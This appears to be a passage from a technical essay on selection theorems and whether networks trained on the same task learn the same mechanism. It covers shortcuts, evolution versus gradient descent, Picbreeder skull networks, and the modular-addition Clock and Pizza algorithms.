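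Larger experiments confirm that data and training settings matter most. Across the 297 grokked runs analysed in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the start of generalization depended mainly on the share of the data used for training and on weight decay. Doubling the weight decay shortened the time before generalization began by about a third, but larger networks did not generalize sooner. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) likewise attributes most of the apparent difference between two architectures to their optimisers and regularization (penalties such as weight decay). Mingard and colleagues' emphasis on architecture therefore doesn't apply to the timing of grokking. Varma and colleagues expect the transition to be less sharp in realistic tasks, where networks combine many mechanisms that differ in efficiency and in how fast networks learn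 them.

### Shortcuts

Grokking is a favourable case because the more efficient mechanism was also the general one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) examined what happens when the simplest feature is only one of several that work. In one experiment, each example joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the example. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit. Scrambling the digits reduced performance to chance, while scrambling the photographs had no effect. The pattern held across architectures, optimisers and types of regularisation. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra et al., 2023) later defined this bias rigorously and established it for networks with a single hidden layer.

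The more recent *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) disputes that networks ignore the photograph completely. It examines the strongest components of trained networks and finds that they generally do pick up the photographs. A network may therefore learn about a feature that has no visible effect on its answers.

The two-parameter example shows a mild version of the same bias. The second input is twice as large as the first, and in the solution (1, 2) it contributes four fifths of the output. If it were ten times as large as the first, it would contribute a hundred times as much.

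A strong shortcut can dominate even if it is sometimes wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a linear model with a core feature of strength β_c, which is always right, and a shortcut of strength β_s, which is right with probability α. The shortcut dominates learning when

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

A shortcut that is right 95% of the time therefore needs to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature. Soudry and colleagues' theorem implies that this model will eventually ignore the shortcut, since the widest-margin boundary depends only on the core feature. But convergence is logarithmically slow, so training may well end before that happens.

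Whether a bias towards the dominant feature does harm depends on which feature is dominant. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with Muon, an optimiser that learns features more evenly, on images of digits with a misleading pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

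### When the simplest solution has the right structure

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) gives a way to predict which feature a network will learn by comparing training to compressing the data. The theory favors the rule with the shortest total description, which is the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections it needs. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time. Correcting its mistakes takes about 0.47 bits per example, so a full model of the environment that takes 1,000 bits and makes no mistakes gives a shorter total after about 1,900 examples. If the shortcut never fails in training, its total stays shorter however much data there is. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from simple to complex features in the order this theory predicts. More data could also lead networks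 to complex cues that are unreliable elsewhere, so it did not always help.

The same reasoning applies to the robot and its sticky door. If the robot only has to bet on 25 attempts, a table of 25 answers is small and may be simpler than calculating the answers from a probability. If it has to bet on series of every length up to 1,000, a table needs about half a million answers, while the robot could instead store one probability and a rule for using it. A bias towards simple solutions then favours the world model. But suppose that every sticky door in training is red and every other door is blue. A robot that judges doors by colour makes no mistakes in training and needs to learn nothing else about them. This robot fits the training data, and simplicity bias makes it more likely, even though a theorem that assumes competence on all doors rules it out.

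Under the right conditions, the bias can even determine how a network represents information internally, which its behaviour leaves open. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) considers a learner biased towards representations that allow simple solutions to its tasks. If simple and complex tasks are equally common, a representation that scrambles the hidden variables behind the data is as good as one that contains them directly. If simple tasks are even slightly more common, then as the number of tasks grows without limit, the best representation contains the hidden variables themselves, though their order and signs may differ. The theorem assumes the learner's bias towards simplicity rather than deriving it from gradient descent.

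## How evolution and gradient descent differ in the structure they leave

Wentworth intended selection theorems to cover both natural selection and the training of networks, and much of their appeal comes from biology. For example, animals that must find their way home have evolved a memory for places. We can safely infer that a network trained to navigate will have one too only if evolution and gradient descent tend to produce similar structures in systems that perform equally well.

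Natural selection works on a varied population, while gradient descent usually adjusts a single network. An animal's survival and reproduction reflect the combined effect of all its genes, whereas a gradient contains a separate slope for every parameter. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, and the brain has something like 100 trillion connections, or about 17,000 per bit. Genes therefore can't set each connection individually and must specify rules of growth and learning that apply to many connections at once. Gradient descent has no such limit because it changes each parameter directly.

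An animal's environment keeps changing, partly because its predators and competitors evolve too, while a network's loss function usually stays the same throughout training. Mutations that don't affect survival can still spread through a population by chance, whereas plain gradient descent doesn't change a parameter whose gradient is zero.

### When mutation and selection amount to gradient descent

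Despite these differences, a very simple kind of evolution turns out to be gradient descent with added noise. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, consider a single network whose parameters all mutate at once, each by a random amount with standard deviation σ. If the mutation lowers the loss U, the network keeps it. If the mutation raises the loss by ΔU, the network keeps it with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β makes selection stricter. Harmful mutations survive less often than helpful ones, so the parameters drift downhill. When σ is small, the average change per mutation is

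−(βσ²/2) ∇U,

which is a step of gradient descent with step size βσ²/2. Random noise with standard deviation σ comes on top.

Evolution is much slower than gradient descent on the one-parameter network from the first section, with loss (2w − 6)². One step of gradient descent took w from 1 to 1.8. With σ = 0.01 and β = 1, evolution needs about 1,300 mutations to move w that far on average, and by then separate runs have scattered by about 0.28 on either side of the average.

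If selection keeps only mutations that don't raise the loss, the network still drifts in the direction of steepest descent, but its speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is. Engineers use a similar rule, called clipped gradient descent, to keep steps from becoming too large.

Whitelam and colleagues assume tiny mutations, a fixed architecture, and a loss that is a deterministic function of the parameters. Their proof covers one network at a time, not a population whose members compete or exchange genes. They note that more elaborate evolutionary methods don't reduce to simple gradient descent.

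The result was also tested in simulations. A network with 90 parameters evolved to reproduce a sine wave, keeping only mutations that didn't raise the loss. The average of 1,000 runs closely followed gradient descent, apart from some discrepancy in the largest parameters. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 runs was almost identical to the network produced by gradient descent. When mutations were too large, evolution could still learn but no longer matched gradient descent. In a further test, with β = 1,000, single runs bore little resemblance to gradient descent, although their average did resemble it.

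Whitelam and colleagues conclude that, averaged over runs, evolution of this kind is equivalent to gradient descent. That holds over a whole run if the loss is bowl-shaped, but not in general. Suppose a network's output is w² and the desired output is 1, so that w = 1 and w = −1 are both perfect. From w = 0.1, gradient descent goes to 1. If selection is lax, some evolving networks will cross zero and end near −1, and the average w will be a value that hardly any run ends with. Similarly, if half the runs learned one algorithm and half another, a network with the average parameters might implement neither. If only improvements are accepted, this discrepancy disappears as mutations shrink, because each run then stays close to the path of gradient descent.

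### What the Price equation adds

The Price equation, a standard tool of evolutionary biology, extends the comparison to populations. It splits the change in a trait's average value from one generation to the next into two terms. The first is the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness, and the second accounts for differences between parents and offspring. If offspring inherit the trait exactly and the population varies only a little, the covariance is roughly the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of fitness. The average then moves in the direction that increases fitness, as gradient descent moves in the direction that reduces loss, and the variance is part of the step size. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), by the biologist Steven Frank, uses this equation to describe natural selection and learning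 algorithms with a single law. The "force" is the push towards better performance, the "metric" rescales that push in each direction, and the "bias" covers other systematic changes.

Evolution and gradient descent can follow the same law and still reach different solutions. In the two-parameter example from the previous section, every solution on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 is perfect, and gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 2). Suppose a population starts at the same point, and its variance in w₁ stays four times its variance in w₂. Selection then moves the average twice as far in w₁ as in w₂, ending at (2.5, 1.25). Both processes follow the same slope to a perfect solution, but the two solutions give different outputs for the new input (1, 0). In animals, the variances also depend on how genes build bodies, so the metric itself evolves.

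### Selection for robustness

Evolution strategies are training methods between these two extremes. The version that recent research mostly uses makes randomly altered copies of a network, scores each copy, and moves the parameters towards the alterations that scored well, without needing gradients.

With small alterations to the parameters, an evolution strategy approximates the gradient. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) argues that larger alterations make it behave differently, because it maximises the average score of the altered copies rather than the score of the unaltered network. Suppose one setting of the parameters scores 10, but half of its altered copies score 10 and half score 0, while another setting and all its copies score 8. The copies average 5 and 8, so an evolution strategy favours the second setting.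 In one of the paper's artificial landscapes, a ring of high scores surrounded a hole where the score was zero. With large enough alterations, the algorithm settled in the middle of the hole because most of the copies landed on the ring.

A larger population only reduces the noise, so it doesn't remove this effect. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) sketches a proof that the method's update approaches a finite-difference estimate of the slope as the number of copies grows. The steps in that estimate are as large as the alterations, so they can still span the hole.

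Lehman and colleagues trained networks of about 167,000 parameters to make a simulated humanoid walk, using an evolution strategy, a gradient-based method, and a genetic algorithm, which mutates a population of networks and keeps the best 5%. All three methods reached similar scores. The researchers then made random changes to the parameters of ten networks from each method, and the networks from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their performance than the others.

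The genetic algorithm's networks were the least robust, even to the smaller mutations used in their training. Evolution alone therefore doesn't explain the robustness. The evolution strategy produced robust networks because its objective directly rewards robustness, and Lehman and colleagues suggest that other training methods could include a similar pressure. Biological evolution can favour robustness indirectly when mutation rates are high enough that fragile lineages lose too many of their offspring.

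### Drift where the loss is flat

Since 2025, researchers have used evolution strategies to fine-tune large language models, allowing a direct comparison with gradient-based training. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks, including arithmetic puzzles and chemistry questions. They compared an evolution strategy that used 30 altered copies of the model per step with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that uses gradients to make a model's better answers more likely. After 100 steps on a single task, the evolution strategy was ahead on three of the four tasks and about 7 percentage points behind on chemistry. After 300 steps, it was ahead on all four.

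After the first task, the evolution strategy had moved the model's parameters 87 times as far from their starting point as GRPO had, and the two directions were almost at right angles. Yet models with parameters partway between the two solutions performed about as well as either.

Hoy and colleagues explain this by the many directions in which the loss is flat. Gradient descent doesn't move in those directions. An evolution strategy does, because it averages only a few random alterations, and the parts that don't affect the score don't cancel completely. The result is a random walk. If each step has size α, there are N copies and d parameters, and nearly all directions are flat, then after T steps the model will have moved a distance of about

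α √(Td / N).

With α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30 and d of about 4 billion, the formula gives a distance of about 87, and the measured distance was 87.3. After 400 steps, the formula gives 173 and the measured distance was 173.0. Almost all of the movement was therefore drift unrelated to the task.

In the two-parameter example, gradient descent stops when it reaches the line of perfect solutions at (1, 2), whereas an evolution strategy would keep wandering along the line. Neutral mutations have a similar effect in a biological population. This drift matters for selection theorems because it lets a process explore systems that perform equally well but may work differently. Given enough time, Whitelam and colleagues' mutating network visits each parameter setting with a probability proportional to e^(−βU). It therefore spends most of its time where there are many near-solutions, as in the Bayesian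 theory in the previous section. Gradient descent with the same noise would do the same, so this tendency comes from the noise rather than from evolution itself.

Changes that are neutral for one task may matter for another. When Hoy and colleagues trained the model on all four tasks in turn, its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. The evolution strategy did better on a test of following instructions. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues had earlier found substantial forgetting with an evolution strategy and attributed it to the large changes in the parameters (*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, 2026).

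Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. They find that the largest changes, a small share of the total, account for all of the improvement on the task, and that models mostly keep their other abilities under suitable settings. They think overfitting to small training sets better explains the earlier results. Hoy and colleagues used only 200 examples per task, so overfitting may have contributed to their result as well.

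Ba and colleagues also found that GRPO and evolution strategies differ when models get many attempts at each question. After training on easy mathematics problems, GRPO models did worse than the original model in 15 of 18 comparisons with 16 or 32 attempts per question. GRPO had improved the first answer but reduced the variety of answers. Evolution strategies improved average results with both one attempt and many, though they improved single-attempt results less than GRPO did.

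This is good evidence that the two methods find different solutions, but weak evidence about mechanisms, since distances between parameters don't show how a network computes its answers. The models had also acquired most of their structure through gradient descent before the comparison began.

### The same picture from different networks

A comparison of networks that draw pictures provides more direct evidence about internal structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) uses networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws one picture. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

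Kumar and colleagues trained another network by gradient descent to draw the same skull, using an architecture that could hold an exact copy of the evolved network. The two pictures looked identical. Each unit's activity can be drawn as a picture, so the researchers could inspect every stage of the computation. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and lasted to the end, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network combined many irregular patterns, and symmetry appeared only in the final picture.

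Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a "fractured entangled representation", because it splits one idea (such as the shape shared by both sides of the face) into separate pieces and mixes unrelated ideas together. The opposite is a "unified factored representation". A network that adds numbers would be fractured in this sense if it used a separate carrying rule for each position instead of the single rule a unified network would use.

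The researchers tested the difference by sweeping a single weight through a range of values and redrawing the picture each time. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, another made it wink, and most sweeps preserved the symmetry. In the trained network, sweeps distorted the skull and almost always broke the symmetry. The useful controls might have been spread across several weights, so they also swept groups of weights in random directions and got the same result. Principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding better coordinates, made the trained network look only slightly more orderly. They found similar differences for a butterfly and an apple.

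However, the sweeps slightly favor the evolved network. Picbreeder made new pictures partly by mutating weights, and its users kept the lineages that produced interesting offspring. The evolved network's ancestors had passed something like the sweep test many times, whereas nothing in the other network's training depended on what happens when a weight changes. This bias doesn't affect the pictures of the units' activity.

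### Separating the possible causes

The two networks differed in much more than the use of gradients. People guided the evolution without a fixed target, and they tend to like symmetry. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between the 20th and 36th generations, long before anything looked like a skull, so later features could build on it. Gradient descent had the finished skull as its target from the start.

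The evolved network also grew during the search, because Picbreeder's algorithm, NEAT, starts with small networks and occasionally adds units and connections. The trained network had its full size throughout. Kumar and colleagues tried gradient descent on the original, sparser evolved architecture, but all three attempts got stuck before they could reproduce the skull. This is a disadvantage of the optimiser, since that architecture was known to be able to reproduce the skull perfectly.

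Activation functions, which determine how a unit responds to its input, explain less of the difference. Picbreeder's networks mix several types, including sine waves and symmetric bell curves, which make regular patterns easy to draw. But the trained network could use the same mixture, and networks with only a standard activation function were fractured too.

Drawing a single picture is also an unusual task. The training data covered every pixel, so the network never had to generalize, and representing each side of the face separately did not increase its error. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation.

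An earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley, which Kumar and colleagues describe, helps to separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the objective. It used NEAT to evolve networks towards fixed Picbreeder images, without people selecting images along the way. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the original Picbreeder networks. Extra size is only a hint of fractured internal structure, but it suggests that evolution loses much of its advantage when it has a fixed target.

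### Regular structure from gradient descent

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) made the opposite change, keeping gradient descent and adding a second objective. A small auxiliary network, which they call a unified factored organizer, is trained to compress the main network's internal activity into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. The main network's loss is its task error plus a penalty for activity that the auxiliary network reconstructs badly. The auxiliary network learns only from the activity it already reconstructs best, so that it doesn't adapt to the irregular parts.

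Sheppard and colleagues judged by eye that, on the Picbreeder butterfly, successful runs produced units with more regular and symmetric activity than ordinary gradient descent did. The results varied with the random starting parameters, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

In a second experiment, they trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on half of the 9,312 possible division problems in clock arithmetic, another task on which networks grok. The table gives the median number of training steps before a network answered at least 99% of new problems correctly, for the version of the penalty that worked best. All of these networks also had weight decay.

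| Addition to the loss | Median steps to generalize | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None (weight decay only) | 98,000 | 1 |
| Penalty, auxiliary network learns from all activity | 38,000 | 2.6 |
| Penalty, auxiliary network learns selectively | 8,000 | 12.25 |

Other versions of the selective penalty made networks generalize 2 to 7.5 times faster. Without weight decay, the best version reduced the median number of steps needed to generalize from 1,255,000 to 11,000, although two of its eight runs didn't generalize within the 4 million steps allowed. These figures count only training steps, not the extra computation for the auxiliary network. The researchers tuned the penalty by trial and error but compared it with only one strength of weight decay, so its advantage over a well-tuned baseline may be smaller.

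Together with the Picbreeder results, these experiments suggest that the objective matters more than the optimiser.

| Method | Fixed target only | Additional or different pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution with NEAT | Bloated networks | Regular internals, when people chose the images |
| Gradient descent | Fractured internals | More regular internals in successful runs, with a learned penalty |

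In both rows, the internals get worse with a fixed target and better with some other pressure. The humanoid experiment also fits this pattern, since two evolutionary methods with different objectives produced the most and the least robust networks. But human choice changed the path of the search as well as its objective, and a penalty on irregular activity is a different kind of pressure from human choice. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that their penalty works by moving training onto a better path. To test whether the path alone is enough to improve the internals, someone could train a network by gradient descent, without any penalty, on the sequence of pictures that led to the skull, and then repeat the weight sweeps.

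The premise "selected for performance" is too vague for selection theorems. Picbreeder's users selected for pictures with promising variations, and Sheppard and colleagues selected for compressible activity. These pressures probably account for much of the structure that resulted, but a theorem about task performance alone does not cover them.

### Arguing from human evolution to trained networks

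AI safety researchers have long used human evolution as evidence of what training might produce. Quintin Pope criticised this in a 2023 post, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, whose title refers to a predicted sudden jump in AI capabilities. Part of his argument is that learning within a human lifetime is a closer match for training than evolution is. Evolution shapes genes, which set up the learning process in the brain that produces a person's knowledge and skills, whereas gradient descent acts directly on the parameters that a network computes with.

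If he is right, the fact that evolution produced brains with maps and plans is weak evidence that gradient descent will produce them. Those structures came from two processes in succession, and the first had to work through the genome, a bottleneck that favours reuse. Kumar and colleagues note that an animal's DNA mostly describes the two sides of its body once, which the trained skull network failed to do.

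One reply is that some trained networks also have two levels. A large language model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Gradient descent produced that ability without directly determining what the model would learn from a particular prompt, much as evolution produced the brain's ability to learn. The analogy with evolution is then reasonable for what a model learns while running, but still weak for structure stored in the parameters, which gradient descent sets individually.

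Another reply is that selection arguments don't depend on how the selecting process works. If an animal or a network needs certain information to do its job, any process that makes it good at the job must supply that information. This is correct, which is why the memory theorems apply equally to evolved and trained agents. But networks that do the same job equally well can still differ in structure. For example, both skull networks did the same job perfectly, and only one treated the two sides of the face as the same shape.

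## Do networks trained on the same task learn the same mechanism?

The two skull networks came from very different kinds of search, so their internal differences are not very surprising. A stricter comparison is to train many networks on one task by the same method, changing only the random starting parameters or a detail of the architecture. If even these networks work differently, a theorem about performance can't determine their mechanism in much detail. Nayebi's corollary about matching memories doesn't settle the question, because it assumes that the memories contain nothing unnecessary.

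### Equal scores, different failures

In an influential early study, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues compared networks only by their behaviour. They trained a common image classifier 50 times on the same photographs, each time from different random starting parameters. On ordinary test photographs, the 50 networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. Two of the networks typically disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs, and on 51% of a set that showed everyday objects in unusual settings.

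D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-back data. They contrast this with cases where a misleading shortcut works on the training data, so one would expect every network to fail in the same way. In their experiments, an arbitrary choice of starting parameters determined how a network failed. They also trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 did this about equally well, but some associated professions with men or women much more strongly than others did. The correlation between these associations and real employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

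Networks that respond differently to the same photograph compute different functions, but they might still use the same general method and differ only in how sensitive they are to blur. To find out, researchers need a task whose mechanisms they can work out completely.

### Addition on a clock

The best-studied task of this kind is modular addition, the clock arithmetic on which networks grok. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered small transformers trained on this task and found that they turn addition into rotation around a circle. If each hour is an angle w (30° on a 12-hour clock), the algorithm has three steps:

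1. Represent each number a by its position on the circle, (cos wa, sin wa). The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.
2. Find the position of the sum with the identity cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and the matching one for the sine. Here the sum is at 390°, which is the same as 30°.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c) and choose the highest. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7 scores −1.

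On a bigger clock, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. With 59 hours, it scores 1 and they score 0.994. Networks therefore use several circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order. On a circle where consecutive numbers are 17 places apart, the neighbours score −0.24. Adding the two circles' scores gives 2 for the correct answer and 0.76 for its neighbours.

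### A second algorithm

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that a small change in architecture could lead to a different algorithm. Step 2 requires multiplying information about one number by information about the other, which a transformer can do with its attention. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it could only add the two positions, the networks still learned the task perfectly.

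They did it by using the midpoint between the two positions. On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 add up to 1, and their midpoint lies in the direction of half past twelve. The midpoint between 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, lies in the opposite direction, towards half past six. The midpoint of every pair that adds up to 1 lies on the line through both directions, and each of the other answers has its own line. The network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. Because the lines divide the circle into slices, Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm and the original one the Clock.

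The Pizza algorithm gives the answer c a score of

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

The extra factor is small when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. A Pizza network therefore depends more on having several circles than a Clock network does. When the researchers removed all but one circle from a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a Clock network with three circles was still 100% accurate.

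Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention gradually between the two extremes, and networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. The switch required stronger attention in wider networks. Width has nothing to do with the task, and networks on both sides of the switch answered every test question correctly.

Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles. Others arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add. By contrast, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circular structure as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Part of the disagreement may come from Zhong and colleagues' strict definition of a circle, which requires the four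 main components of the arrangement to be almost pure waves.

### Whether the two algorithms are really different

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenge Zhong and colleagues' distinction in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined hundreds of networks and found that those with ordinary attention form almost the same internal shape as those with fixed attention. In the layer just after attention, the units that share a circle respond to the pairs of numbers as if the pairs were spread over a flat disc. Adding two positions produces this shape, which also appears in a trained Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

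Networks that received the two numbers side by side, not added together, formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut) instead of a disc. A torus records each position separately, and flattening it in the right way gives the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore treat the two shapes as members of one family.

I don't think this removes the difference that Zhong and colleagues measured. Confidence in the correct answer depended strongly on how far apart the two numbers were in their example Pizza network, and much less in their Clock network. Two networks can form the same shape in one layer and process it differently afterwards. But the newer study does show that the networks have more in common than their names suggest.

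### Combining shuffles

Clock arithmetic is an example of a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form another group, in which the order of two shuffles can matter. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine operations from seven groups and proposed one algorithm for all of them.

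The network represents each operation by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one operation after the other. It first multiplies the matrices for the two inputs. Then, for each possible answer, it multiplies the result by the inverse of that answer's matrix and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum is largest for the correct answer. For clock arithmetic, the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2 cos w(a + b − c), so the Clock algorithm is a special case.

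To check this account, Chughtai and colleagues replaced the activity of a network's hidden units with the exact matrices, and the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the main matrix from the activity, the network did worse than guessing.

A group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, and the networks did not all learn the same ones. For five cards, the simplest set contains only the numbers 1 and −1, which show whether a shuffle amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. Another uses 4 × 4 matrices. Most of 50 networks with different random starting parameters learned these two sets, but some learned sets with larger matrices or learned more than two sets. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that universality holds in a weak form, since all the networks used the same general algorithm, but not in a strong form, since which matrices a network learned depended on chance.

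Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied networks trained on the same card-shuffling task and described a different algorithm. In their account, the networks sort shuffles into classes called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the top card to third place, and use these classes to work out the answer. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, credit *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) with reconciling the two accounts. If that is right, much of the disagreement was about how to describe the networks rather than how they worked.

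### One algorithm at a high enough level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these mechanisms are versions of one abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of equally spaced numbers, and only one number below 91 is in both sets.

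In a trained network, each unit responds to a range of neighbouring answers on one of the circles, a range that McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. One range includes many answers, but ranges from several circles overlap mainly at the correct answer. By a theorem in the paper, four randomly chosen circles are enough on a 59-hour clock to give at least an even chance that the correct answer scores higher than every other by a tenth of the maximum score. Making the clock a hundred times bigger raises the number of circles needed only to eight.

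The evidence for this account covers many architectures and training settings. In most cases, the researchers could replace every unit's activity with simple waves and the network still answered everything correctly. Similar mechanisms appear in quite different systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image-generating model to add numbers shown as pictures, and the model also combined periodic features using trigonometric identities.

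The account is universal partly because it leaves many details open. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a standard search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. It covers both networks that use a handful of circles and networks that use all 29 possible ones on a 59-hour clock. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned representation of their inputs use all of them, and adding a layer or a learned representation sharply reduces the number. The researchers don't know why, and they haven't tested groups between the simplest (clocks with a prime number of hours) and the most complex (shuffles).

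Whether networks learn "the same mechanism" therefore depends on how much detail the description includes.

| What is compared | Result for modular addition |
|---|---|
| Answers | The same in all networks that learn the task fully |
| General method | Overlapping periodic features in most networks studied, though Zhong and colleagues found some they could not explain |
| How the two inputs are combined | Depends on architecture; researchers dispute how large the differences are |
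| Number of circles | From a handful to all possible ones, depending on architecture |
| Which circles | Varies with the random starting parameters |

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that no single level in such a list is the true one, and that researchers should choose the level that suits their purpose. Predicting whether a network will work on new sums requires knowing its general method, while disabling its ability to add requires knowing which circles it uses.

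### Counting the parts that carry an answer

Networks also differ on tasks other than arithmetic. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s so far, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find where a network stored its running answer, they copied the activity of some units from a run on a different sequence and checked whether the output changed to match that sequence. The smallest set of units that worked at least 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

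These counts depend on the 90% threshold. If the best pair of units works 89.9% of the time, the count is three, and a tiny change in the parameters can reduce it to two. With a 95% threshold, the count for one language model went from two to three and back during the second half of its training, while its accuracy hardly changed. Some of the variation between networks may therefore reflect only small differences in how strongly the same parts contribute.

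### Several explanations of one network

Even a single network may have more than one good explanation, so two researchers could describe identical networks differently. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found an example in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Researchers often explain such abilities by finding a circuit, a small part of the network that can do the task when everything else is switched off.

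Chen and colleagues searched for one circuit and then for another, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. Both circuits produced the right name every time. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the total. They shared only 96, which is roughly twice as many as two random selections of those sizes would share. When the researchers searched for 20 circuits, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking as circuits were added. They also found a circuit with only three connections, and could find good alternatives after removing any one of the three.

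However, switching off only the first circuit reduces accuracy to 46%, slightly below chance, even though 93% of the second circuit remains in place. Either the few connections they share are vital to the second circuit or the rest of the network interferes with it. So a circuit that can do the task alone may not be how the whole network does it. The search also has a very large number of possible circuits to choose from, since it selects about 1,200 of more than 32,000 connections. I would find the result more convincing as evidence about GPT-2's mechanism if the same search failed on a network that had never learned the task.

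The broader point has theoretical support. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) reports that Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. Chen and colleagues note that this earlier work used much simpler networks and tasks than their own.

### Comparing networks without explaining them

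If explanations aren't unique, it may be easier to test whether two networks work alike than to say how either works. Sun and Toneva propose making variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a variant's internal activity is more similar to its own original's than to the other network's. The score is 1 if this comparison can't distinguish the two networks and 0 if it always can.

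The researchers first tested the method on networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list contained each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sorted the list and two that counted, and made 100 networks from each. The average score was 0.43 among the networks that sorted, but 0.01 between networks that sorted and networks that counted. The method can therefore detect a broad similarity between algorithms that differ in detail.

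Sun and Toneva then compared language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the sentence-completion task. The average score was at least 0.73 within each family but only 0.13 between them. Earlier manual analysis had found that the two families use different circuits, and that larger Pythia models use the same method as smaller ones. This suggests that researchers could sometimes study a small model to learn about a large one.

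The method requires knowing which parts of a network don't matter. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took this information from previously published circuits. If Chen and colleagues are right that many circuits can explain the same ability, choosing a different circuit might change the score.
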